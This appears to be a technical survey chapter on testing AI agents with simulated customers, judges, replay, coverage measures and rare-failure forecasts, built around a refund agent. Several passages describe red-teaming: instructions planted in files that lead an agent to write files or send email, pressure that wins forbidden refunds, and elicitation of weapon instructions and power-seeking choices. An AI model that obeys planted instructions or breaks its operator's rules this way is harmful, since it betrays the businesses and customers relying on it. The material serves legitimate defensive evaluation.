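*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent fixed and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, an agent running on GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between tests of two versions of an application could mistake this nine-point difference for an improvement.

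*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026), a newer comparison, found a wider gap. It tested an agent based on GPT-5.5 on 375 tasks with seven simulators, and the agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulator. Jain and Sandhu also checked whether each simulator had followed its instructions. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken its instructions, usually by giving information before the agent asked for it. The agent made about one fewer tool call in these conversations than in its other successes, so it had passed an easier test than the one the designers wrote. For example, if a simulated customer gives her delivery date in her first message, the retailer doesn't learn whether the refund agent would have looked it up.

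Jain and Sandhu point out that following instructions is different from being realistic. Many real customers volunteer their phone number, so a simulated customer who does so against instructions can still be realistic. But a simulator that ignores its instructions doesn't produce the customer the campaign planned, so the retailer should check both realism and instruction-following.

#### Calibration error

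An average can hide large errors when they run in opposite directions. Suppose the retailer has equal numbers of easy and hard scenarios, and the refund agent handles them correctly at these rates:

| | Simulated customers | Real customers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy scenarios** | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| **Hard scenarios** | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| **Average** | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

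The averages match perfectly, but the simulation is wrong by ten points on every kind of scenario. Calibration error captures this by ignoring the direction of each difference. It is the sum, over all difficulty levels, of

(share of conversations at that level) × |success with real users − success with simulated users|

Here it is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10, or 10 points. Zero would mean the simulation predicts the real success rate at every level.

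Seshadri and colleagues measured this error on 18 shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. For American participants overall, the error was 15.1 points. It was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group, in 39.4% of tasks compared with 50.6%. Among participants aged 55 and over, that gap was nearly 19 points.

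The study can't show that dialect alone caused the difference, because all the participants in the first group were White and all those in the second were Black. Whatever the cause, the simulation would have given developers the least accurate picture of the customers the agent served worst.

Changing the simulator's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customers to use politeness sparingly, which cut the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. When they gave the simulated customers a name and a city from a particular country, the error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and barely changed for Nigeria. A retailer with customers in several countries would have to check each group separately.

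### Do simulated users make tasks too easy or too hard?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users create an "easy mode" for agents. Seshadri and colleagues find the same for moderately difficult tasks. On the hardest tasks, however, their agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a simulation can be too easy in one place and too hard in another, as in the retailer's table. Both studies also found that simulated users were easier for the agent overall. On the 18 tasks that Seshadri and colleagues used, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated users and 45.2% with American participants.

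The finding about the hardest tasks is also partly due to how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. They ran each task five times with simulated users and put it in the hardest group if the agent failed all five. Simulated success in that group is therefore 0% by definition, and success with people can only be equal or higher. If the agent would succeed on a task 31% of the time with either kind of customer, it would still fail all five simulated runs 16% of the time by chance, and the task would then count as one that simulation makes look too hard. For tasks where all five simulated runs succeeded, success with people can only be equal or lower, so the selection can only make simulation look too easy.

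Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by grading each task on its average success across all their simulators. They also used more tasks and a different agent, so the sizes of the two effects needn't match. There is fairly good evidence that off-the-shelf simulators make agents look better overall. It is still unclear whether they make agents look worse on the hardest tasks, because the evidence for that comes from three tasks and a selection rule that favours that result.

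### Simulators trained on real conversations

Training a model to be a helpful assistant prepares it poorly to play an impatient customer, so several groups have trained simulators on human conversations instead. *ConvApparel* (Meshi and Goldman, 2026) describes a dataset that Google researchers built for this purpose, with more than 4,000 conversations in which people shopped for clothes with an AI assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to either a helpful assistant or a deliberately bad one that misread keywords and returned poor search results. Afterwards, participants reviewed the conversation and reported how satisfied or frustrated they had felt at each turn.

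To test whether a simulator had learned something general about shoppers, the researchers trained it only on conversations with the good assistant, then had it talk to the bad one, which had frustrated people. The trained simulator showed more frustration and rejected more recommendations, as did one that received examples of real conversations at each turn. A simulator that had only written instructions mostly stayed polite and patient.

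This matters to the retailer because a simulator that has only memorised how customers talk to the current agent would be little use for testing what happens when the agent behaves differently. The retailer could run a similar check by making a copy of its refund agent slower and worse at understanding requests, and seeing whether the simulated customers lose patience.

Meshi and Goldman report that a program trained to tell human from simulated conversations identified nearly all of those produced by even the best of these simulators, partly because the grammar was perfect and the turn-taking predictable.

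Later simulators have narrowed the gap. *OdysSim* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that improved on its starting model on Zhou and colleagues' index, mainly in the behavioural scores. In *MIMESIS* (2026), Phan, Huynh and colleagues trained a model of similar size on human conversations, people's own explanations for each message they sent, and 13 awkward habits taken from real users. These habits include keeping a requirement secret, gradually changing the goal, and refusing to answer a clarifying question.

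On one benchmark that compares whole conversations with human ones, MIMESIS scored 94.0 out of 100 and Claude Opus 5, the best general model tested, scored 80.6. Both could stay in character, and most of the difference came from how they released information and paced the conversation. Zhou and colleagues had also found simulated customers very unlike people in these two respects.

Phan and colleagues also compared success rates for an agent based on GPT-5.5. The agent succeeded 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading general models played the customers, and Phan and colleagues give 63.6% as the rate with people. Its success rates with the trained simulators were all within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, that figure is identical to the one from Zhou and colleagues, whose participants talked to an agent based on GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused it, some of the gap reflects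 a better agent rather than easier customers.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes simulators trained with a reward for replies that a language model could not tell from a real user's. Human raters also found the replies more lifelike, but the paper warns that a simulator trained this way may learn to exploit the judging model's weaknesses.

### What a failure with a simulated user shows

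These comparisons measure how often an agent completes its task, not how many failures testers found or whether real customers run into the same ones. If an agent succeeds more often with simulated customers, the simulation probably also reveals fewer of its weaknesses, but no one can work out from a 14-point gap in success rate what share of failures was missed. The simulators in these studies also played whatever customer the task described, while a fuzzing campaign deliberately uses difficult ones.

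How realistic the simulated users need to be depends on what the developer wants to learn. To find failures, a campaign needs simulated customers varied enough to trigger them, and it does little harm if travellers with a flight in an hour are far more common than they are among real customers. If the refund agent pays one of these simulated travellers on day 41, the retailer knows that its agent can break the 30-day rule, but not how often it will do so in actual use.

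Estimating how often the agent will give forbidden refunds requires data on real customers. Suppose it gives them in 30% of simulated conversations with hurried customers who are past the deadline, and such customers account for 0.5% of real conversations in the retailer's chat logs. Multiplying the two gives 0.15%, or 15 forbidden refunds in every 10,000 conversations. This estimate assumes that real hurried customers press the agent as hard as simulated ones do, which the studies above give good reason to doubt.

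Having people rate how natural the simulated messages sound doesn't help much here either. In *VISTA* (2026), which describes a toolkit for simulating users, two graduate students rated 150 conversations for each use case. Ratings like these catch messages that nobody would write. But a hundred simulated customers can each be plausible and still be a very poor sample of the retailer's customers if they all write in complete sentences, speak the same dialect and give up after two refusals.

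To check how well its simulated customers represent real ones, the retailer could take these steps:

1. Collect a few hundred real chats and divide them into two sets, one for improving the simulator and one for checking it.
2. Compare simple measures, such as message length, how early customers give their order number, and how often they object to a refusal. Look at the whole spread as well as the average.
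3. Repeat the comparison for each large group of customers, such as those who write in a second language.
4. Ask people to play a small selection of the simulated scenarios, including easy and hard ones from every part of the policy.
5. Run the campaign's main scenarios with a second simulator and see whether the conclusions change.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set that tests whether the main conclusions hold. The human sample can be too small to measure rates precisely. With 100 conversations, a measured success rate of about 50% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way, so the retailer could detect a simulator that is badly wrong but not one that is slightly off. Agreement between two simulators is even weaker evidence, since both may simulate users who are too patient.

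### False alarms and missed failures

Even if the simulated customers are perfectly realistic, a campaign's results are only as reliable as its judge. A false alarm is an acceptable conversation that the judge marks as a failure, and a missed failure is a failed conversation that the judge passes.

Both can be estimated by having people label a sample of the conversations. Zhou and colleagues give a small example from their own quality control. They used GPT-5 to screen out participants who hadn't played their role properly, and one of the researchers independently labelled 51 sessions:

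| | Person: unacceptable | Person: acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: unacceptable** | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| **Judge: acceptable** | 2 | 34 | 36 |
| **Total** | 11 | 40 | 51 |

The judge raised a false alarm on 6 of the 40 acceptable sessions (15%) and missed 2 of the 11 unacceptable ones (18%). It worked well for the researchers' purpose, because 34 of the 36 sessions it accepted (94%) were acceptable. It would be less useful for finding failures, since only 9 of the 15 sessions it flagged (60%) were unacceptable. With only 11 unacceptable sessions in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 48%.

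#### Why rare failures produce mostly false alarms

The share of the judge's flags that are correct depends on how common failures are. Suppose a judge with the same error rates reads 1,000 of the refund agent's conversations, and 20 of them contain a real failure. It flags about 16 of those 20, along with 15% of the other 980, which is 147 conversations. Of the 163 flagged conversations, only about one in ten contains a real failure.

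An automated search makes this worse, because it builds on the judge's false alarms and can fill later rounds with variations on one mistake. The judge's error rate can therefore be much higher on the search's output than on ordinary conversations, so the labelled sample should come from the campaign itself.

#### Drawing the sample

Many teams read only the conversations that the judge flagged. This reveals false alarms but not missed failures, so the retailer needs random samples of both the flagged and the unflagged conversations. Two people should label each conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, which might sway them. Two are needed because disagreement between them often shows that the policy itself is unclear.

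Suppose they label 60 of the 163 flagged conversations and find 6 real failures. That is 10%, which suggests about 16 failures among all 163. They also label 200 of the 837 conversations that the judge passed and find 1 failure, or 0.5%, which suggests about 4 among all 837. The retailer can then estimate that the judge caught 16 of about 20 failures, or 80%.

The second estimate is much less certain than the first. If the judge missed 4 failures, a sample of 200 has a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. Finding none would let the retailer conclude with reasonable confidence only that the judge missed no more than about ten, which is still a lot compared with the 16 it caught. Estimating missed failures therefore takes far more reading than estimating false alarms.

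A scripted check can replace some of that reading. The retailer's payment log lists every refund after day 30, and any that was passed is a failure the judge missed. Jain and Sandhu used a similar check on their judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which graded whether simulated phone customers had followed their instructions. The tool records showed 54 conversations in which the customer had skipped a required action, such as changing a setting on the phone. The judge had passed the customer on every criterion in 23 of these.

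A developer who wants only an overall failure rate can correct the judge's figure with the estimated error rates:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

For the judge that flagged 163 of 1,000 conversations, this gives (16.3 − 15) / (82 − 15), or about 2%, which is correct. But when failures are rare, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can change the result a lot. If the retailer had estimated that rate as 14% instead of 15%, the result would have been 3.4%. With a judge this prone to false alarms, it is better to have people confirm each flagged failure.

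#### Scripted rules and human opinions as judges

Scoring with scripted rules also produces errors. τ-bench marks a conversation as a success if the shop's records end up in exactly the expected state. When Zhou and colleagues compared these marks with the survey, people regarded 70.6% of the marked failures as successes, and 33% of the marked successes as failures or only partial successes. Some of the disagreement probably arises because some tasks have more than one valid solution, and exact matching counts only one as correct.

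The survey is also an imperfect standard. Participants judged as customers, and a customer may be pleased with a refund that the shop's policy forbids. For the retailer, someone with the policy and the payment log should decide whether the agent broke a rule. Customers' opinions are a better guide to whether they found the agent helpful, and language models are poor substitutes for those opinions. GPT-5.1 rated the τ-bench agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length.

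### Confirming a finding by replay

Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, show how much checking can shorten a list of findings. They adapted Go-Explore, a search method that archives the situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further. They used it to test an agent based on GPT-4o-mini with tools for files, email, web pages and running commands, and planted malicious instructions in some of the files the agent might read.

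Any suspicious pattern flagged by an automatic detector counted as a finding. A verified attack required an instruction in text from an untrusted source, followed immediately by a dangerous action that succeeded. The most elaborate version of the search produced 26 findings, of which 5 (19%) were verified attacks. Another version, which gave bonus points for apparent progress towards an attack, produced 18 findings and no verified attacks.

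The number of findings also depended heavily on chance. With identical settings and five different random seeds (the starting points for the program's random choices), one version of the search produced between 0 and 16 findings. The 19% doesn't apply to other campaigns, because the target was a small, old model, most of the tests used a single seed, and some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. But a developer who compared two search methods by their number of findings could easily have picked the one that found no real attacks.

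The three conditions establish that the action came after the planted instruction, which is not quite the same as showing that the instruction caused it. An agent might have deleted the file anyway. Replaying the conversation with and without the suspected cause is a stronger test. For the refund agent, a full confirmation could go like this:

1. **Save the starting point.** Keep the versions of the application and model, the settings, the invented orders, every customer message and the tool log.
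2. **Check the breach.** Compare the log with the policy, and make sure the simulated customer did what the scenario required.
3. **Replay the messages.** Send the same customer messages from the same starting point 20 times, and count the failures.
4. **Remove the suspected cause.** Replay the conversation another 20 times without it, for instance by deleting the hidden line from the courier's notice.
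5. **Let the customer respond.** Run the scenario again with a live simulated customer, because saved messages may stop making sense when the agent's replies change.
6. **Ask a person to try.** For failures with ordinary customers, have a colleague play the customer in her own words.
7. **Look for duplicates.** Compare the cause with those of earlier findings.

The second step is to remove failures caused by the simulated customer. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and blamed the user alone for 40% of them. Suppose a simulated customer on day 12 is supposed to ask for a refund but accepts an exchange. A judge that checks only for a refund would wrongly record that the agent refused a valid claim. Real customers make mistakes too. In failed conversations with people, the user alone was to blame 62% of the time, so the retailer should still test how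 the agent handles confused customers, but it shouldn't record a sensible response to one as a breach.

The fourth step needs enough runs to separate a cause from chance. Suppose the agent pays a refund in 7 of 20 runs with the hidden line and in none of 20 without it. If the line made no difference, all seven refunds would fall in the first group less than 1% of the time, so the line almost certainly matters. With only two refunds, both would fall in the first group by chance about a quarter of the time, so the retailer should do more runs.

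Sometimes the agent fails even without the suspected cause. The finding still stands, but the explanation changes. If the agent pays for the boots on day 41 even when the customer has no flight to catch, her hurry wasn't the problem, and the retailer should look at how the agent checks delivery dates.

A finding that never recurs may still be real, since twenty replays without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. If the payment log shows a forbidden refund in the original run, the agent did pay it, and the retailer should record a rare failure. If the only evidence was the judge's reading of an ambiguous sentence, the retailer should mark the finding as unconfirmed and stop replaying it, because each further replay raises the cost per confirmed failure.

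The final step can shorten the list again. All five verified attacks from the most elaborate search by Bhatt and colleagues were of one type, in which planted instructions led the agent to write a file or send an email. If the five attacks shared a cause, the 26 findings contained only one distinct failure that was confirmed.

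## Measuring how much has been covered

Confirming a campaign's failures and removing the duplicates doesn't tell a developer how much of the application the campaign reached. In ordinary software, a tool can measure this by recording which lines and branches of the code have run (a branch is a point where the program can go one way or another) and comparing them with the total. Even that total is uncertain, because some code can never run and, according to *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), no method can decide in general whether a piece of code is reachable.

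An AI application also contains code, but much the same code runs whether the refund agent refuses a late refund or pays it. Coverage therefore has to be measured over behaviours, and because there is no agreed list of them, every coverage figure depends on a list that someone chose. RoleFUZZER covered more than 98% of its grid in most campaigns, but that figure doesn't measure anything the grid omits. Suppose a customer returns her boots on day 12 and gets a refund, then opens a new chat and gets a second refund for the same pair. Both payments are within 30 days and below $200, and none of the retailer's four rules forbids the second one. A grid based on those rules has no cell for it, so the retailer could reach 100% coverage and still issue double refunds.

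A list can also include things that rarely happen. Ghate and colleagues found that the combinations their campaigns never reached made little sense for the role.

The retailer can check its own list by trying to match 300 real chats to its entries. If 45 of them match no entry, the list leaves out about 15% of customers' conversations.

### Measures of coverage and variety

Suppose the retailer runs two attack campaigns of 100 conversations each, using the earlier grid of four attack styles and five consequences (20 cells). Its staff confirm the failures and sort them by cause:

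| Cause | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Believes a pasted document | 36 | 8 |
| Gives way to a plea of hardship | 4 | 5 |
| Loses track of a request split over several messages | 0 | 3 |
| Shows an order to anyone who knows its number | 0 | 2 |
| Miscounts the days and refuses a valid refund | 0 | 2 |
| **Total failures** | **40** | **20** |

Campaign A broke the agent twice as often, but it comes out worse on every measure of coverage or variety:

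| Measure | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate, per conversation** | 40% | 20% |
| **Grid cells reached** | 5 of 20 (25%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| **Causes found** | 2 | 5 |
| **Normalised entropy** | 0.20 | 0.91 |
| **Gini-Simpson index** | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| **Vendi score** | 1.4 | 4.3 |

#### Cells and clusters

Grid coverage is the share of cells reached, so it depends on how much testing a cell needs to count as reached. If only 11 of the 17 cells campaign B reached had five or more conversations, a retailer that required five per cell would report 55% coverage instead of 85%.

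Wei and colleagues use a stricter version, which counts a category only if an attack succeeded there:

coverage = categories with at least one score above the threshold / all categories

Their search must keep this figure above a minimum, so many variants of one attack aren't enough. However, the figure depends on the application's weaknesses as well as on the tests. If the refund agent never discloses another customer's order, that category stays empty even after a thousand good tests, and coverage never reaches 100%.

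Counting clusters of failures doesn't require a list drawn up in advance. The retailer's staff grouped failures by cause, which takes time. Ghate and colleagues used a program to group conversations by meaning, but they fixed the number of clusters at 32 beforehand, so the total doesn't measure how many kinds of behaviour exist and is useful only for comparing campaigns. Grouping by meaning can also hide important differences. For example, "It came 12 days ago" and "it came 41 days ago" are nearly the same sentence, but only one supports a valid claim.

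#### Entropy and the Gini-Simpson index

A count of causes ignores how evenly the failures are spread. Normalised entropy measures this on a scale from 0, when every failure has the same cause, to 1, when all causes are equally common. With *p* as each cause's share of the failures and *K* as the number of causes on the list, it is

normalised entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p* / ln *K*

For campaign A, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the sum is 0.325. Dividing by ln 5 (1.609) gives 0.20. This result again depends on the list of known causes. If the retailer had run only campaign A, it would have known of two causes, and the same failures would have scored 0.47.

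The Gini-Simpson index is the chance that two failures picked at random have different causes:

Gini-Simpson index = 1 − Σ *p*²

For campaign A, the score is 1 − 0.81 − 0.01, or 0.18. In small samples the score is slightly low, because both picks can be the same failure. He and colleagues use a correction that would raise campaign B's score from 0.74 to 0.77.

He and colleagues report both measures because entropy responds more to rare categories and the Gini-Simpson index more to dominant ones. If campaign B had missed its last cause and instead found two more failures from its first cause, its entropy would have been 17% lower and its Gini-Simpson index 11% lower.

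Attacks that use varied methods don't necessarily have varied consequences. When He and colleagues ran ASPIRE with two different attacking models, the methods of the successful attacks were about equally varied, with entropies of 0.775 and 0.768. But the second model's attacks caused a much narrower range of harm, with an entropy of 0.593 compared with 0.903 for the first.

#### The Vendi score

The measures above treat two failures as either the same kind or completely different. The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, allows for degrees of similarity. The tester gives every pair of items a similarity between 0 and 1, puts these numbers in a table, divides the table by the number of items and calculates its eigenvalues, λ, which show how far the items vary independently of each other. Then

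Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

The result is an effective number of different items. Two identical messages score 1, and two completely different ones score 2. Two messages with a similarity of 0.8 give eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1, and score 1.4. For the retailer's table, failures with the same cause have a similarity of 1 and all others 0. Campaign A's 40 failures therefore count as 1.4 different causes, and campaign B's 20 failures count as 4.3.

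On this score, the simulated users Ghate and colleagues created with their grid were 19% more diverse than those created without it. The score is only as good as its similarity measure, and if that measure were based on wording, the same problem would arise with the 12-day and 41-day messages.

#### Why a high success rate can go with poor coverage

A program can raise its attack success rate by reusing a weakness it has already found, while attempts at something new usually fail. He and colleagues ran ASPIRE's two experts separately. The expert that builds on promising attacks succeeded in 45.5% of tests and found 24 distinct combinations, while the one that explores new routes succeeded in 40.0% and found 81. A developer choosing between them by success rate would therefore have picked the one that found fewer combinations.

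### When the tests find no failures

Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, warn that people now use language models so much that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release. A test campaign that finds no failures therefore still leaves some risk, and a simple rule gives an upper limit for that risk.

If the agent fails in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

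(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. With 240 clean tests, the bound is 3/240, or 1.25%. By the same rule, the retailer needs about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure at least once.

A bound of 1.25% can still allow many failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries to get the expected number of failures. A retailer with 200,000 conversations a month could therefore have up to 2,500 failures a month even after 240 tests with no failures. The paper repeats the calculation with strict, medium and broad definitions of failure, because the forecast depends on the definition.

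The rule holds only if the judge catches every failure and the tests are independent. If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the bound rises to 3/(0.8 × 240), or about 1.6%. If the retailer ran 24 scenarios ten times each, it has learned a good deal about those scenarios but has tested only 24 of the situations customers might create. For a new situation, the bound is closer to 3/24, or 12.5%.

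### Estimating how many failure types remain

The rare failures that a campaign has found give a clue to how many failures it has missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, took this idea from ecologists, who have spent decades learning to estimate how many rare species they miss when they collect insects in a rainforest. In Böhme's version, each test is an insect, and its species is some property that a program can record, such as the path the test takes through the code. He hypothesizes that almost all the information about undiscovered species comes from the rare ones already found.

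The simplest estimate is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised during the Second World War while working on the Enigma codes:

chance that the next test shows a new type = *f*₁ / *n*

Here *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. Suppose 1,000 of the retailer's tests reveal 30 types of failure, of which 12 appeared once and 6 appeared twice. The chance that the next test shows a new type is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so the retailer can expect to run about 83 more tests to find one. This works because any of the 1,000 tests could have come last, and in 12 of those cases the last test would have shown a type that none of the others had.

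A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of types, with *S* as the number found so far and *f*₂ as the number seen exactly twice:

total types ≈ *S* + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

For the retailer, this gives 30 + 0.999 × 144/12, or about 42, so the tests have found roughly 71% of the types. The missing 12 types are all rare, which is why the next test has only a 1.2% chance of showing one. Böhme also gives a formula for what further testing would bring, where *f*₀ is the estimated number of missing types and *m* is the number of extra tests:

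new types ≈ *f*₀ × [1 − (1 − *f*₁/(*n* *f*₀ + *f*₁))<sup>*m*</sup>]

Another 1,000 tests would reveal seven or eight more types. Ecologists advise against forecasting much beyond a doubling of the sample.

#### Deciding when to stop

Böhme demonstrated the estimates on a fuzzer that ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a program library for reading images. Without them, someone watching the fuzzer sees how many paths it has found and how long ago it found the last one. The second figure is misleading. After 12 hours the last new path was 18 minutes old, and after 24 hours it was 31 seconds old, as if the fuzzer had sped up. In fact it was nearly done:

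| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs tried** | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| **Paths seen exactly once** | 447 | 95 |
| **Chance that the next input finds a new path** | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| **Estimated share of paths found** | 77.6% | 97.9% |

Six more days of fuzzing raised the share by only about two percentage points.

Böhme shows that the Good-Turing estimate is useful even when the fuzzer has never crashed the program. Any crash would count as a species not yet seen, so the chance of finding a new species is an upper limit on the chance of a crash. The retailer could treat each distinct sequence of tool calls in a conversation as a species. If 1,000 tests without a failure produced nine sequences that appeared only once, the estimate would be 0.9%. That is a weaker limit on failures than the 0.3% from the 3/*n* rule, but it shows that the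 tests are still reaching new behaviour, so stopping now would be premature.

The retailer should treat the whole sequence of tool calls as one species. If it counts each call separately, one rare route with three unusual calls adds three to *f*₁. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem in ordinary software, where the standard estimate of residual risk is too high because pieces of code tend to run together. A developer who relied on that estimate might keep testing an application when there was little left to find.

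Böhme's method also requires that the same input always belongs to the same species, which is untrue of an agent that answers differently from run to run. He suggests treating a program's random choices as part of the input, which makes each run a separate test. The messages must still vary, because a thousand runs of the same plea about the boots can reveal only what that plea can cause.

### Why each new failure costs more than the last

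Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, used more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs to measure how much extra computing power helps. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines, the fuzzer needed less than a minute to find vulnerabilities that took one machine 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding additional bugs in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines, for instance by two, for each new bug.

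They explain this with the expected number of types found in *n* tests, where *p* is the chance that a single test shows a given type:

expected types found = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>]

Suppose the refund agent has six types of failure. The most common occurs once in 10 conversations, the next once in 100, and so on down to once in a million. On average, 100 tests find 1.7 of the types, 1,000 tests find 2.7 and 10,000 tests find 3.7, so finding one more type takes ten times as many tests.

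Böhme and Falk estimated the results for thousands of machines by rescaling the times from ordinary runs. They assumed that the machines would share discoveries without any overhead, so finding a new bug probably takes more computing than they estimated. They also studied conventional programs, most of which could process over 1,000 inputs a second, far faster than anyone can run conversations with a refund agent. The same mathematics should apply to repeated random tests of an AI application, but nobody has shown that the effort needed to find each new failure rises at the same rate. Their result is also about doing more of the same testing. A new attack style or a different kind of customer can make a rare failure common, and may cost far less than running ten times as many conversations.

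### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Several groups have looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running hundreds of thousands of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that a message that causes no harm in one run may still cause it in 2% of runs. They call this percentage the message's elicitation probability. As a tester tries more messages, the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular pattern, which the forecast extends to larger numbers of messages.

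The forecasting method takes the ten highest probabilities in the test set, converts each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fits a straight line relating the scores to the logarithm of their rarity. In effect, −ln *p* for the best message shrinks by the same factor each time the number of messages grows tenfold. Suppose the best message in 100 wins a refund 1% of the time, and the best in 1,000 does so 5% of the time. Then −ln *p* falls from 4.6 to 3.0, a factor of 0.65. Applying that factor again predicts a success rate of 14% for the best message in 10,000, and once more predicts 28% for the best in 100,000.

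Jones and colleagues tested the method by asking Claude models from 2024 for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all sample sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

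They also forecast the chance that at least one request succeeds when each is sent once:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance of at least one failure across many requests can be high even when each request is very unlikely to cause one. If 10,000 customers each have a 0.01% chance of getting a forbidden refund, the chance that at least one gets it is 63%.

In another test, closer to AI applications, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 sets of instructions, each turning a model into an assistant for a field such as sales or medicine. They forecast how likely the worst set was to make the model choose a harmful option, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no set in the sample had yet made the harmful choice more likely than not.

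Most of the tests on chemical and biological substances took the shortcut of reading the probability that the model assigned to one fixed harmful sentence. A retailer that rents its model may have to run each message repeatedly instead, and running 1,000 messages 100 times each would take 100,000 conversations. Jones and colleagues tried repeated runs on a smaller scale. In 75% of cases, their forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

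#### Reaching rare failures in stages

Later work tries to reduce the number of runs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that interrupts a model while it writes its replies and gives more of the budget to those that look more likely to end in failure. This gives more reliable estimates than plain sampling. However, the method uses the model's internal signals to pick the replies, so it suits developers who have access to the model itself.

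*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that splits a rare event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. The retailer could adapt this using its scale from 0 to 4. Suppose the agent accepts a false claim in 10% of conversations, agrees to pay in 5% of those, and completes the payment in 2% of those. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02, or 1 in 10,000. The retailer could estimate this rate by running 300 conversations for each stage, 900 in total, with each later stage continuing from saved conversations that had reached the one before. It would need about 30,000 ordinary conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. The saved conversations must be a fair sample of those that reached each stage, since using only those most likely to end in the failure would make the estimate too high.

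An estimate for one message may not hold for a slightly different one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), rewriting the same harmful query in 25 ways could change how often it produced harm by several orders of magnitude. The retailer should therefore spread its repeated runs over many wordings of the plea for a late refund.

### Where the assumptions fail

All these estimates treat the tests as random draws from a fixed population. An automated search violates that assumption by design. Suppose the retailer's program has found 12 failure types once each and then writes five successful variations on each. Every type has now appeared six times, so *f*₁ is zero and the Good-Turing estimate has fallen to 0%, although the program hasn't tried anything new.

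A search can also get better at finding failures as it goes. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, call this adaptive bias and propose estimators that allow for it. Ten minutes into the libjpeg-turbo campaign in Böhme's earlier tests, his formula predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the code's statements by the fifteenth minute. It had run 83.3% by then, because it had learned to reach a new part of the program. Böhme argues that this bias shrinks as a campaign goes on and discoveries slow down, which is less reassuring for a campaign of a few hundred conversations than for one of 100 million inputs.

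The 3/*n* rule has the same problem. A RoleFUZZER campaign of 240 conversations with no failures would not support the 1.25% bound, because the planner chooses most scenarios based on earlier results. Only about 36 conversations start from collected situations without a target. For those, the bound is about 8%, and even they aren't a random sample of real users. A retailer that wants an estimate of the failure rate as well as a list of failures should set aside part of its budget for conversations chosen at random, regardless of earlier results. If 300 of these produce no failures, the bound is 1%.

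*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes the opposite approach, using first-round results to pick the messages most likely to hide a failure and running those again. This is a sensible way to find more failures, but the retailer can't use the share of reruns that fail to estimate how often customers will see one.

Random sampling can't account for customers that the simulator never produces. Böhme compares a fuzzer to a net that can't catch species smaller than its mesh. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost never sends the very short messages that real people often write. If the refund agent mishandles such messages, a retailer that uses GPT-4o to simulate customers could run thousands of tests without a failure, calculate a very low bound and still have a common failure in its live chat. The bound may be badly wrong for real customers even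 though it is correct for simulated ones.

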